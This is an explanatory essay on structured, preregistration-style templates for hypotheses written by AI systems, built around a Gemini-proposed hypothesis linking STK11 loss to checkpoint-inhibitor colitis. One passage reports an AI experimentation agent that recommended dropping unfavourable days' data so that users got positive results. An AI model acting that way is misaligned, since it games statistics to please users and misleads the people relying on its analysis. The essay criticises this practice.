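# Preregistration-style templates for hypotheses proposed by AI

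## Why AI-proposed hypotheses are hard to check, and what a template asks for

A hypothesis template is a fixed set of fields that must be filled in before a hypothesis is accepted for testing. The fields cover details such as which people the claim is about, what result to measure and which way that result should move. These templates are modelled on preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before they see the results. Scientists developed preregistration for their own hypotheses, but AI systems now also write hypotheses in large numbers. An AI-proposed hypothesis is a claim about the world that an AI system has written and nobody has yet tested. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that in May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two such systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist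 and FutureHouse's Robin, which propose hypotheses, design experiments and change course when the data come in.

May, Greß and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to read letters about patients with advanced lung cancer and propose a single new, clinically relevant hypothesis. One answer, which they label H1, was roughly that among patients with non-small cell lung cancer whose tumours have a mutation in the gene KRAS and whose treatment includes an immune checkpoint inhibitor, those who also have a loss-of-function mutation in a second gene, STK11, face a "significantly increased risk" of severe (grade 3) colitis. Immune checkpoint inhibitors remove a restraint on the immune system so that it attacks the tumour, but the more active immune system can also cause colitis, an inflammation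 of the bowel.

The letters describe imaginary patients because privacy law makes it hard to send real records to a cloud model. The team drew up a table of 14 clinical variables for 240 such patients and had two language models other than Gemini write the letters from it. Gemini then read batches of 80 or 160 letters and proposed one hypothesis per run. The paper lists five hypotheses from each batch size. An oncologist rated every hypothesis on its biological plausibility, its novelty, and whether the letters supported the reasons given for it.

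H1, which came from 80 letters, had a "fully correct" justification, low to moderate plausibility and high novelty. The other four hypotheses from 80 letters also had fully correct justifications, but only one of the five from 160 letters did, and two were wrong about the data. Only two of the ten hypotheses had high novelty, and they were also the two with the lowest plausibility.

"Fully correct" means less than it seems to. May and colleagues do not name colitis among the variables in their paper, so a link between STK11 and colitis in the letters may well come from something the two letter-writing models happened to add. May and colleagues did not test any of the ten hypotheses, which they call exploratory, and none of the three ratings covers whether the hypotheses are testable.

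Still, H1 is a good example of its kind, as comparison with a vaguer, invented hypothesis on the same subject shows: "STK11 mutations may worsen the side effects of immunotherapy in lung cancer." A hospital statistician who wanted to test that would first have to ask whether it covers all lung cancers or only those with a KRAS mutation, whether any change in STK11 counts or only one that disables the gene, and whether patients receive immunotherapy alone or with chemotherapy. The statistician would also need to know which side effects count, how severe they must be, how many months after the first dose they can occur, and which patients to use for comparison. Because "may worsen" fits any result, including no difference at all, the statistician would also have to ask what data would show the claim to be wrong.

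H1 specifies perhaps half of this. It gives the patients, the gene change, the side effect and the direction, but no time window. It leaves unclear whether grade 4 colitis, which is worse than grade 3, also counts, and whether "significantly" means a large increase or just one that passes a statistical test. It also omits how many real patients have both mutations, get the drug and develop severe colitis, which determines whether the hypothesis can be tested at all.

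Gaps like these do damage because someone will fill them later, after seeing the results. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues imagine a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, looks at five health outcomes, finds a benefit on one, and concludes that this was the outcome that mattered. If the treatment has no effect, and the five outcomes are independent and each tested at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

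Human scientists also write vague hypotheses, but they usually have a study in mind, and a colleague can ask them about it. A language model can be asked too, but it composes its answer on the spot, and a second run may give a different one. The prose of a proposal is also little help in judging whether the proposal is good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the main weakness of language models as the fact that how plausible a sentence sounds is only weakly connected to whether it is true. According to the paper, a model may also present a known idea as new or invent a mechanism with no physical meaning.

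Using another model to sort the hypotheses has not worked well so far. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had proposed from puzzles in the scientists' own papers, and language models then rated the same hypotheses on the same scale. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the qualities rated. The scientists gave weak ideas low ratings, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, all from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) say in their survey of the field, *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation*, that computed scores in general often have little to do with whether a hypothesis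 is feasible in the real world.

In mathematics, a weak filter matters less because checking a candidate takes almost no effort. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A model can write a hypothesis in ten seconds, but researchers can't assemble a cohort of sequenced lung tumours to test each one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends separating generation from acceptance by having one part of the system propose hypotheses and independent parts then look up prior work, formalize each proposal, derive its predictions and discard any proposal that no observation could distinguish from its rivals. A template is one way to formalize a proposal.

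### Where preregistration comes from

Medicine adopted preregistration first. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, initially to help the public find trials to join. It became a tool against bias when the editors of leading medical journals announced, in 2004 and 2005, that they would consider a trial only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (2005) gives their main reason as selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others. The textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* cites a comparison of cardiovascular trials in which 17 of 30 had significant results before the registry's rules took hold, and 2 of 25 did afterwards. Other things about trials also changed in those years, so the rules may not have caused the drop.

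In 1966 the psychologist David Bakan wondered whether researchers should register their choice of statistical test, or perhaps mail themselves a letter so that the postmark would prove they had chosen in advance. Little came of the idea until 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine studies in a top journal that seemed to show people sensing the future. In one study, participants guessed the position of erotic pictures better than chance, with a p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no real effect) of 0.013. But Bem had tested five categories of picture, and the standard correction for five tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Readers could not tell whether he had expected the effect for erotic pictures alone.

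Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites the best-known replication figures, which come from a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half the size. In December 2015, the behavioural scientists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) launched AsPredicted, a website that turns the answers to eight short questions into a time-stamped, one-page document. Preregistration has since become ordinary in the field.

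Preregistration makes clear which work is exploratory, searching data for hypotheses, and which is confirmatory, testing a hypothesis fixed before anyone looked at the data. Nosek and colleagues stress that science needs both. People easily confuse the two, often without any intent to deceive, because once they know a result, they feel they had expected it all along. This confusion undermines the statistics, since a p-value below 0.05 is decent evidence when it comes from the only test anyone ran but close to worthless when it is the best of 200.

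By this standard, H1 is exploratory. Gemini arrived at it by reading the letters, and the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also be used to test it. The oncologist's judgment of "fully correct" confirms that the reasons given for H1 appear in the letters, where Gemini found them.

### Researcher degrees of freedom, p-hacking and HARKing

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in design and analysis that a plan leaves open. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term and illustrated it with a routine choice. People who study reaction times discard responses that are too fast to be real. In about 30 articles, the paper found "too fast" defined as the fastest 2.5% of responses, or as anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher can pick whichever one favors their hypothesis.

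Picking whichever helps is p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. To show how far this can go, the same researchers had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After an adjustment for the age of the students' fathers, the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040).

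They also simulated the practice on random data with no effect in it. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add ten participants per group if the first test failed, control for gender or not, and drop one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Kerr coined the word in *HARKing* (1998). In an example from FORRT's *HARKing*, a researcher analyses several subgroups, finds an effect in one, and writes an introduction that "predicts" it. *The Costs of HARKing* reviews Kerr's twelve supposed costs, finds them misconceived, misattributed or short of evidence, and concludes that it is too early to blame HARKing for low replication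 rates. That may be right, but the objection to testing H1 on the letters that produced it does not depend on how much harm HARKing has done so far.

AI reduces the work that all of this takes. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps people run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. The experimenters wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended that they remove readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it whether their result was significant in any seven-day period. An analyst's working hours used to limit how many such searches could be run. Vaccaro illustrates how much room there is to search. Across 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment, which tested whether an arbitrary number sways language models' estimates, the measured effect ranged from strongly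 positive to strongly negative.

### Fixing what a claim says, and fixing when

A preregistration fixes both the content of a claim and the date someone made it. A template can do either without the other, but people tend to assume it does both.

Suppose a lab registers the vague sentence about STK11 and side effects on 1 March and opens its patient records on 2 March. The time stamp is genuine but nearly useless, because the sentence also covers skin rashes and inflamed lungs, and the lab can move on to those if colitis shows no difference. Now suppose a model reads the hospital's records first and then writes a version of H1 that is precise down to the month. The claim is clear, and a second hospital could test it fairly, but testing it on the first hospital's patients would only find the same pattern again.

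A well-completed template is not evidence that the claim came before the data. This is easy to forget when a language model proposed the hypothesis, because the filled-in fields look so much like a preregistration.

### Falsifiable, checkable, true

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The idea is Karl Popper's, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he contrasted general relativity with psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory predicted how far the sun would shift the apparent position of distant stars, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted that prediction. Popper thought psychoanalysis ruled out nothing, because it could explain equally well a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who jumps in to save the child.

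Being falsifiable doesn't make a hypothesis any more or less likely to be true. For example, "STK11 loss halves the risk of severe colitis" is as falsifiable as H1, but at most one of them is true.

H1 is a claim about risk, so even ten patients with both mutations and a healthy bowel would not refute it. Many people with a raised risk stay well. Only a pattern across many patients can count against such a claim, and until someone decides in advance which pattern would, H1 is falsifiable only in a loose sense.

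Checkability is a stricter standard than falsifiability, because someone other than the author must be able to test the claim from what is written down. Suppose Gemini proposed that colitis becomes more common as a patient's "immune activation score" rises, but one company keeps the formula for the score secret. The claim is falsifiable, since the company could compute the scores and find no such trend, but nobody else can check it. Publishing the formula would make the claim checkable without changing its wording. Popper allowed for a similar change with Copernicus's sun-centred theory, which at first gave astronomers nothing to test and became scientific once they had found ways to test it.

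### The fields

Many systems still accept hypotheses as prose. The benchmark *Before the Action* (2026), which scores models on proposing hypotheses, prompts them for a single falsifiable or assessable claim in "a short paragraph of plain prose", with a numbered research plan beside it. The plan makes this better than prose alone, but the population, predictor and endpoint are all in the one paragraph, so a reader has to find them or notice that they are missing.

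*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) goes further and defines a research hypothesis as a bundle of four parts,

$$H = (c, \pi, d, a),$$

where *c* is the claim, *π* the plan for investigating it, *d* the criteria for deciding and *a* the alternative explanations. The hypothesis is testable when the plan is feasible with the data and resources at hand, and when its possible outcomes, read through *d* and *a*, could support, weaken or bound the claim. Testability on this definition is relative. H1 might be testable for a large cancer network and untestable for a single clinic.

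AsPredicted's eight questions look like an obvious thing to borrow, and they fit less well than one might expect. They cover how the researcher will measure the outcome, assign participants, exclude outliers and settle the sample size, all on the assumption that whoever fills in the form is about to run the study. Simmons and colleagues even hold that the prediction is not the critical part of a preregistration; the plan is. An AI-proposed hypothesis often arrives with nobody lined up to test it, so its template has to pin down the claim itself. Older formats do some of this, such as medicine's PICO, which splits a clinical question into patients, intervention, comparison and outcome. A fuller template has these fields:

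- Population: the rules for which people, samples or cases are in and which are out.
- Predictor: the exposure, treatment or trait that should go with a change in the endpoint, and what to compare it with.
- Endpoint: the measured result, with its time window.
- Direction: whether the endpoint should rise, fall or stay the same.
- Smallest effect size of interest: the size below which an effect is too small to matter.
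- Decision rule: which results support the claim, which refute it and which leave it open.
- Validation feasibility: whether the data, sample size, methods and money for a test are within reach.
- Record: when the system wrote the claim, and what data it had seen by then.

A model can fill in every field and still produce an untestable hypothesis, for example by writing "patients" under population and "may change" under direction. How much a template helps therefore depends on which answers it accepts. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) criticizes output formats more broadly, arguing that they limit what a model can express and that designers choose them for convenience rather than for what a scientific hypothesis needs, including falsifiability.

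## Template formats and how a system is made to fill them in

The best-known format for medical questions is PICO (population, intervention, comparison, outcome). An example is whether patients with advanced lung cancer (P) live longer (O) with an immune checkpoint inhibitor plus chemotherapy (I) than with chemotherapy alone (C). According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments*, practitioners of evidence-based medicine introduced PICO in the 1990s to make questions about clinical trials clearer. It then became the standard for systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on one question.

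Toxicologists can't assign people to breathe a pollutant for 20 years, so their template, PECO, replaces the intervention with an exposure. *A primer on systematic reviews in toxicology* defines an exposure by its conditions, such as the substance, the route into the body, the duration and the range of doses. Its example compares adult rats that swallow a chemical over a long period with rats that don't. Almost everyone has had some exposure to the industrial chemical PFOA, so *The Navigation Guide*, a review of whether PFOA affects fetal growth, compares people who had more exposure with people who had less.

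Some questions don't fit either form. *Towards a framework for systematic reviews of the prevalence of exposure* discusses reviews of how many workers face a given hazard, which have a population and an exposure but no outcome or comparison. The European guidance has separate short forms: PO (population and outcome) for descriptive questions, and PIT (population, index test and target condition) for the accuracy of a medical test.

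H1, the colitis hypothesis that Gemini proposed to May and colleagues, is about a mutation, which no doctor assigns, so PECO suits it better than PICO. A bare form looks like this:

| Field | Entry for H1 |
|---|---|
| Population | Patients with non-small cell lung cancer and a KRAS mutation whose treatment includes an immune checkpoint inhibitor |
| Exposure | A loss-of-function mutation in STK11 |
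| Comparison | Patients of the same kind without that mutation (H1 only implies this) |
| Outcome | Severe (grade 3) colitis |

The form makes the comparison group explicit, which is an improvement, but it has no place for "increased risk" because PICO and PECO frame questions, not predicted answers. Someone who believed that losing STK11 protects patients from colitis would fill in the four boxes the same way.

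A model can also easily put things in the wrong box. If it enters the checkpoint inhibitor as the intervention and "no checkpoint inhibitor" as the comparison, the resulting question is whether these drugs cause colitis, and oncologists already know that they do.

### PICO as a data structure

A program can't do much with a paragraph, but it can search, sort and compare named fields. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *A phenotype-driven and evidence-governed framework for knowledge graph enrichment and hypotheses discovery*, use a shortened PICO for this purpose. Their system groups people in health data into clusters with similar patterns of symptoms and habits. For each cluster, an algorithm estimates a causal graph, a diagram of which variables seem to influence which others. A language model then proposes hypotheses from the graph, each in the form

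$$h_i = (Pop_i, I_i, O_i),$$

with a population, an intervention or exposure, and an outcome. One of their examples asks whether a social engagement intervention improves depressive symptoms in highly stressed students. The system turns the three fields into a query for PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and keeps the papers that match well enough.

Their tuple leaves out the comparison. This does little harm in a literature search, which depends mostly on the right topic words, but anyone running the study would need to know whether the other group of students gets nothing, ordinary counselling or a different activity.

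Bâra and Oprea also use the causal graph to stop the model from proposing hypotheses that contradict it, such as one that reverses an arrow. This excludes some nonsensical hypotheses, but the algorithm estimates the arrows from data, and where it gets one backwards, the rule excludes the correct hypothesis.

*Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system whose template restores the comparison and adds a fifth field. A language model reads a clinician's free-text description of one patient and proposes three types of hypotheses: mechanistic (caffeine worsens this patient's anxiety), intervention (a therapy for insomnia would reduce the anxiety) and diagnostic (undiagnosed ADHD explains the symptoms better). For each hypothesis, the model writes several PubMed queries in the form ⟨P, I, C, O, focus⟩, where the focus field describes the query's priority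 in free text.

SCEPTER writes several queries because PubMed results depend heavily on wording. One hypothesis can therefore come with several populations or outcomes. This variety is useful for finding papers, but in a test it would reintroduce researcher degrees of freedom.

### DiscoveryBench and the scoring of hypotheses

An earlier format came from the need to mark a model's answers. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a benchmark led by the Allen Institute for AI, gives a system one or more datasets and a question, and the system must analyse the data and state a hypothesis. Its builders took 264 such tasks from more than 20 published papers and generated another 903. Two sentences can make the same claim in different words, so they needed a way to compare claims part by part. They write a hypothesis as

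$$h := \psi(c, v, r),$$

which reads "under context *c*, variables *v* have relationship *r*". The context works like a population, and if nobody states one, it defaults to the whole dataset.

To score an answer, GPT-4 breaks it and the published finding into single claims, pairs up the claims whose contexts match, and compares the rest:

$$\mathrm{HMS} = \mathrm{ctx}_{F1} \times \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i=1}^{|M|}\left(\mathrm{var}_{F1,i} \times \mathrm{rel}_{acc,i}\right)$$

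*M* is the set of matched pairs. The context and variable terms measure how much the two versions overlap, from 0 to 1. The relationship term is 100 for an exact match, 50 if the answer is broader than the finding but includes it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose H1 were the published finding, and a system answered that STK11 loss "affects" the rate of severe colitis in the same patients. The answer gets 50 because the context and variables match but the relationship is too broad. An answer that STK11 loss lowers the rate gets 0. A system that is less than 50% sure of the direction therefore scores higher on average by leaving it out, even though the format has a place for it.

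The score has other weaknesses. *GenoMAS* (2025) points out that many of the questions name the variables, and sometimes the direction, so a system can score well by repeating the question without looking at any data. It also treats the score as noisy and averages three runs of the judge. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) adds that the score measures agreement with the reference hypothesis and can't show whether the system ran its analysis correctly. The best system scored about 25 out of 100 in 2024, and *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites a later best of 33.7.

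### Which fields each format has

More recent formats require more detail. The benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) has separate slots for direction and size. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has models propose machine-learning experiments by filling in six fields: a gap in the literature, the hypothesis, the smallest test that could decide it, the deciding measurement, the result that would support it and the result that would refute it. *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (Park, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a schema that includes testable predictions for hypotheses about irradiated cells.

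In the table, "yes" means the format requires the item, either in its own field or within another one. "Partly" means the item fits in an existing field, but the format doesn't require it.

| Format | Population | Comparison | Direction | Size | Refuting result | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO and PECO | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Three-part tuple, Bâra and Oprea | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
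| SCEPTER query, Bâra and Oprea | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *DiscoveryBench* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| *Searching for What Matters* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Before the Action* | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| DiscoveryRSI's four parts | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cell Painting schema, Park and colleagues | Set by the prompt | Set by the prompt | No | No | Partly | No |
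| Six fields, Wang and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The formats differ mostly because they serve different purposes. The formats descended from PICO record only topics, because that is what a literature search needs. The two data-analysis benchmarks compare answers with a truth already known to the evaluator, so they need details of the relationship but not a refuting result. Refutation and feasibility matter when nobody knows the answer and someone must decide whether to spend money finding out.

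Few systems that propose research ideas require each proposal to specify what result would refute it. Wang and colleagues compared their format with eight similar systems and found that three partly require supporting and refuting results, while the other five don't require them.

### From an instruction to a rejection

The simplest way to get a model to fill in a format is to ask for it in the prompt. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) prompts a model to propose "plausible, testable hypotheses", which a second model then tests on data. The first model is then instructed to use the results to add qualifiers that make the hypothesis more specific and narrow the definitions of its features. An instruction like this is easy to add, but the model may follow it only loosely. This one is also risky because the model adds the qualifiers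 after seeing a result, so the narrower hypothesis needs to be tested on fresh data.

Structured output is a stronger measure. The designer asks for JSON, a text format of named fields and values, such as `"outcome": "grade 3 colitis"`. Some software also blocks any text that would break the format as the model writes. Both methods control only the format. For example, *Before the Action* asks for JSON with two fields, but a model can put any paragraph in either one.

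Controlled vocabularies also restrict what a field can contain. If a direction field accepts only "increase", "decrease" or "no change", a model can't enter "may worsen". Vocabularies work well when a short list covers every possible outcome, as it does here, and less well for fields such as biological mechanism, where the right answer may not be on the list.

Next, an ordinary program checks the model's answer. It can confirm that every required field has an entry, that numeric fields contain numbers, that each label is on the allowed list, and that any source the model cites exists. If a check fails, the program rejects the answer and the model tries again. Wang and colleagues allow two retries, and Park and colleagues allow three.

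Retries push a model to fill every field, even when it has no basis for an entry. H1, for example, has no time window. If a template required one, Gemini would probably supply "within 12 months" on the second attempt, and readers couldn't tell whether the number came from the letters, from medical knowledge or from the need to pass the check. SCEPTER partly addresses this problem when it turns the clinician's notes into fields, by instructing the model to fill a field only if the text explicitly supports the entry. A hypothesis template could likewise accept "not stated" as a valid entry and leave a person to decide whether the gap matters. The program would then still reject malformed answers, but it wouldn't encourage the model to invent entries.

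### A worked case: hypotheses about irradiated cells

Park and colleagues used all of these measures together. They exposed human retinal cells to radiation at five low dose rates for nine weeks and photographed them with Cell Painting, which stains the parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes so that software can measure size, shape, brightness and texture. Radiation this weak changes cells only slightly, and biologists have few established explanations for the changes.

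For each of the 45 combinations of week and dose, Gemini 3 Pro received a prompt with three main kinds of evidence: an observation listing how the irradiated cells differed from untreated cells that week, descriptions of similar-looking cells from a public library, and extracts from the literature. Every item had an identifier.

Gemini had to answer only in JSON. Each hypothesis had to include an identifier, a biological process, a summary, references to at least one observation and at least one retrieved item, testable predictions, a confidence level and one of 11 process labels, such as "DNA damage response", "senescence-like" (resembling aged cells that have stopped dividing) or "other/uncertain". A program rejected any answer that broke the schema, lacked a citation or cited something that was not in the prompt.

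All 45 prompts produced acceptable answers, with 136 hypotheses in total and no invalid citations. The program would have rejected any hypothesis with an invalid citation, so the failure rate of Gemini's first attempts would be a better measure of the model. Each prompt contained only one observation, so there was only one way to follow the rule about citing an observation. The rule about retrieved items left some choice, and 91% of the hypotheses cited a similar cell from the library while 75% cited the literature. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, a valid citation doesn't show that the cited item supports the claim.

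They therefore also checked whether each process label fits the measurements. For every label, they listed the features that should change and, for some, the direction of change. For example, senescent cells should be larger. A label's score is the share of the most-changed features that appear on its list. The average score was 0.43 across 14 combinations of dose and label. The best-fitting label scored 0.24 at the weakest dose, and the best-fitting label at the strongest dose scored 0.89. Park and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the score responds to real changes in the cells.

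The paper's own example suggests another explanation. For week 4 at the second-highest dose, Gemini proposed a senescence-like state with high confidence, and seven of the eight features in the prompt were on the senescence list, which gave a score of 0.875. One of the seven was a measure of texture contrast, which senescence should raise. In these cells it had fallen slightly, but it still counted as a match because the formula ignores direction.

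The length of the lists matters even more. The software measured nine basic features, and the senescence list includes eight of them, so that label scores at least 7/8 on any eight features, whatever the cells do. "Metabolic reprogramming", the label Gemini used most often, has only two features on its list and can't score above 2/8. The best scores at the two highest doses were 0.875 and 0.889, which are 7/8 and 8/9, and the best at the lowest dose was 0.236, which is between 2/9 and 2/8. Much of the rise in scores with dose probably comes from which labels Gemini chose, so it is weak evidence of how well the labels fit.

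Neither check covers the testable predictions, the field that matters most for falsifiability, or the confidence field, which there is reason to distrust. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model assigned a probability to each of its hypotheses. When one hypothesis held and another did not, the one that held had the higher probability only about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, was 0.30. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

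### What a fixed form leaves out

A PICO-like form describes a link between an exposure and an outcome, and many scientific hypotheses don't fit it. For example, a biologist might think that tumours that have lost STK11 through mutation send out a signal that provokes immune cells in the bowel, causing colitis. The form has fields for the mutation and the colitis but not for the signal, which is the mechanism. An existence claim, such as "there is a planet beyond Uranus", has no exposure or comparison group. It is also hard to refute, because searchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. The prediction of Neptune was testable because Urbain Le Verrier had calculated where to point the telescope.

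New concepts are a particular problem for controlled vocabularies, because nobody can list a process that nobody has thought of yet. In the Cell Painting study, a hypothesis about such a process would have had to go under "other/uncertain", a category that held only 3 of the 136 hypotheses. Park and colleagues accept that their list may lump distinct mechanisms together. Separate forms also fail to show how a theory's predictions are connected. General relativity predicts the bending of starlight, a shift in Mercury's orbit and slower clocks near heavy objects. Each prediction could have its own form, but the forms would not record that the failure of one counts against the theory behind the other two.

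Critics can therefore object that templates push AI systems towards simple claims about two variables, and H1 illustrates this. Gemini may have meant that losing STK11 makes checkpoint inhibitors more dangerous. Testing this interaction requires patients who don't take the drug as well as patients who do, because people with the mutation might get more colitis anyway. The PECO form defines the population as patients taking the drug, so it compares only those with and without the mutation. A hospital could confirm that version without learning whether the drug contributed to the colitis.

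*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such losses. Language models stated hypotheses as they chose which candidates to test next, and GPT-5-mini then sorted these hypotheses into a schema. The schema tied each hypothesis to individual options, so effects that involved a combination of options dropped out, even though the models had proposed them. Many other hypotheses were hard to label. For example, one about an inverse correlation between temperature and aromatic compounds could end up under "other".

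One reply is that forms can be nested. DiscoveryBench lets any variable in a hypothesis be the outcome of another hypothesis, which produces a tree. In its example, a galaxy's visibility depends on its distance and colour, and its colour depends on its size and the density of its stars. The biologist's idea about STK11 could likewise become two linked forms, one from the mutation to the signal and one from the signal to colitis. DiscoveryBench can also join claims with "and" or "or", so it can express the claim that a product's popularity rises with age among men under 20 and falls with age among men over 40. For mechanisms, nesting answers much of the objection, though someone still has to notice that the idea has a middle step and ask for it.

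Wang and colleagues used two controls to address the worry that their six fields might be "a handicap on creativity". A model acting as judge did not favour either version when the same content appeared as prose and as fields, and it did not consistently prefer proposals with the refuting result filled in over otherwise identical ones without it. These controls show that the format doesn't distort the judging, but they don't test whether it narrows the ideas, because both versions in each pair contained the same idea. The proposals also beat a naive baseline, but that baseline was built from keywords and templates. A fair test would have one model propose hypotheses from the same papers, with and without the six fields, and compare the range of hypotheses.

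Designers could also have the model write freely first and fill in the form afterwards. This protects the original idea but risks the losses that GPT-5-mini's sorting caused. It therefore makes sense to keep the prose next to the fields, so that a reader can see what was lost. Wang and colleagues had their models write straight into the fields, which avoids losing content in conversion but gives the form more influence over what the model proposes.

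Different kinds of claim may need different forms, as reviewers found when they added PO and PIT to PICO. For explanations, *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* uses a format from the philosophy of science in which general laws and particular starting conditions together imply the thing to be explained. A burst balloon follows from the law that heating a trapped gas raises its pressure and the fact that somebody left the balloon in a hot car. The hypothesis is the missing law, and the model searches for candidates. This format suits mechanisms and theories better than PICO does, but it suits H1 worse, because a patient's colitis can't be deduced from a raised risk of it.

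## Naming the population, the predictors and the endpoint

A hospital database has tables of drug orders, doses and diagnosis codes, many of which staff entered for billing, but no column for "patients on immunotherapy". Before anyone can test H1, somebody has to write rules that a program can apply to those tables to determine whether each patient belongs in the study, has the STK11 mutation and developed severe colitis. Researchers call this step operationalisation, which means turning an idea into a variable that a program can compute from data.

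### Turning a phrase into a cohort

A cohort needs an index date, the day from which the program counts time for each patient. In *Risk factors for immune checkpoint inhibitor colitis*, Chu, Schalkamp and Rudrapatna (2026) searched the records of six University of California health centres for traits associated with colitis, using the day of the first dose as the index date. The same date suits H1, because counting from the cancer diagnosis would include months before the patient received the drug, when it couldn't have caused colitis.

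Inclusion and exclusion rules determine who is in the study population. Chu and colleagues began with 20,413 people who had received a checkpoint inhibitor. They kept the 12,295 who had one of the cancers under study and no history of a tumour in the gut. They then removed 1,251 people with earlier non-infectious colitis, 745 with a recorded pregnancy or abortion, and 34 who were too young or had incomplete records. This left 10,265 people, about half of the original group. The phrase "patients on immunotherapy" describes both groups, so it is too broad to identify the study population.

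A rule such as "no earlier colitis" also needs a baseline period, the time before the index date that the program searches for colitis. If one analyst searches back one year and another searches back ten, a patient who had colitis three years before the index date is included in the first cohort and excluded from the second. A patient who moved to the hospital a month before the index date is included in both, even if they had colitis before, because the hospital has no earlier records. Many studies therefore also require a minimum length of records before the index date.

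H1 has no follow-up window, the period in which a case of colitis counts. The sources report different onset times, so they don't suggest an obvious length. *Immune Checkpoint-Induced Colitis* gives a median onset of seven weeks after the start of treatment. Among Chu and colleagues' patients, the median was five months, and a quarter of the cases came after month 11. A 90-day window would catch most cases in the first source and fewer than half in the second. It also matters whether the window extends past the end of treatment. The study *Polygenic risk score for ulcerative colitis predicts immune checkpoint inhibitor-mediated colitis* stopped following patients without colitis when their treatment ended, but colitis can begin after the last dose.

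The unit of analysis is what one row of the final table represents, such as a patient, a course of treatment, a hospital visit or a month. Chu and colleagues used one row per patient per month to track things that change, such as antibiotic use. One row per patient is enough for H1. If each row were a hospital admission instead, a patient with four admissions would count as much as four patients with one admission each.

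A bigger problem is that H1's phrase for the treatment, "a regimen that includes a checkpoint inhibitor", covers drugs with very different risks of severe colitis. *Importance of endoscopic and histological evaluation* cites a meta-analysis in which severe colitis affected 1.3% of patients on drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1, 9.1% of those on drugs that block CTLA-4, and 13.6% of those on both types. Suppose that 20% of patients with STK11 loss get both types, compared with 5% of other patients, and that everyone else gets only a PD-1 drug. Even if STK11 loss has no effect, about 3.8% of patients with it and 1.9% of the others will develop severe colitis, and H1 will look true.

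The population field should therefore name the drugs, or the analysis should compare patients on the same drugs. May and colleagues came closer to this elsewhere in the study. To test how well Gemini counts, they asked it how many patients had a KRAS mutation, were born before 1970 and received a first-line treatment that included pembrolizumab, a PD-1 drug. A program could use those criteria to select patients with little rewording.

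### The predictor

"Loss-of-function mutation in STK11" is imprecise because a sequencing report lists particular changes in the gene, and someone has to decide which of them disable it. *Clinicopathological correlation of p40/TTF1 co-expression in NSCLC and review of related literature* (2022) reports changes in STK11 in up to 30% of non-small cell lung cancers. It says the gene can be inactivated by nonsense mutations, which cut the protein short, by point mutations, which may alter a single building block, and by deletions. A cautious analyst might count only deletions and mutations that cut the protein short, while another might also count every point mutation that the laboratory calls harmful. The second analyst would find more patients with the mutation, but some of them would probably have a working gene.

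Untested patients are easier to misclassify. When Chu and colleagues found no record of a diagnosis or drug, they assumed it was absent, which is a normal and mostly harmless rule for diagnoses. If a program applied the same rule to STK11, it would put every patient whose tumour hadn't been sequenced in the comparison group as "no mutation". The field should define the comparison group as patients whose test covered STK11 and found no mutation.

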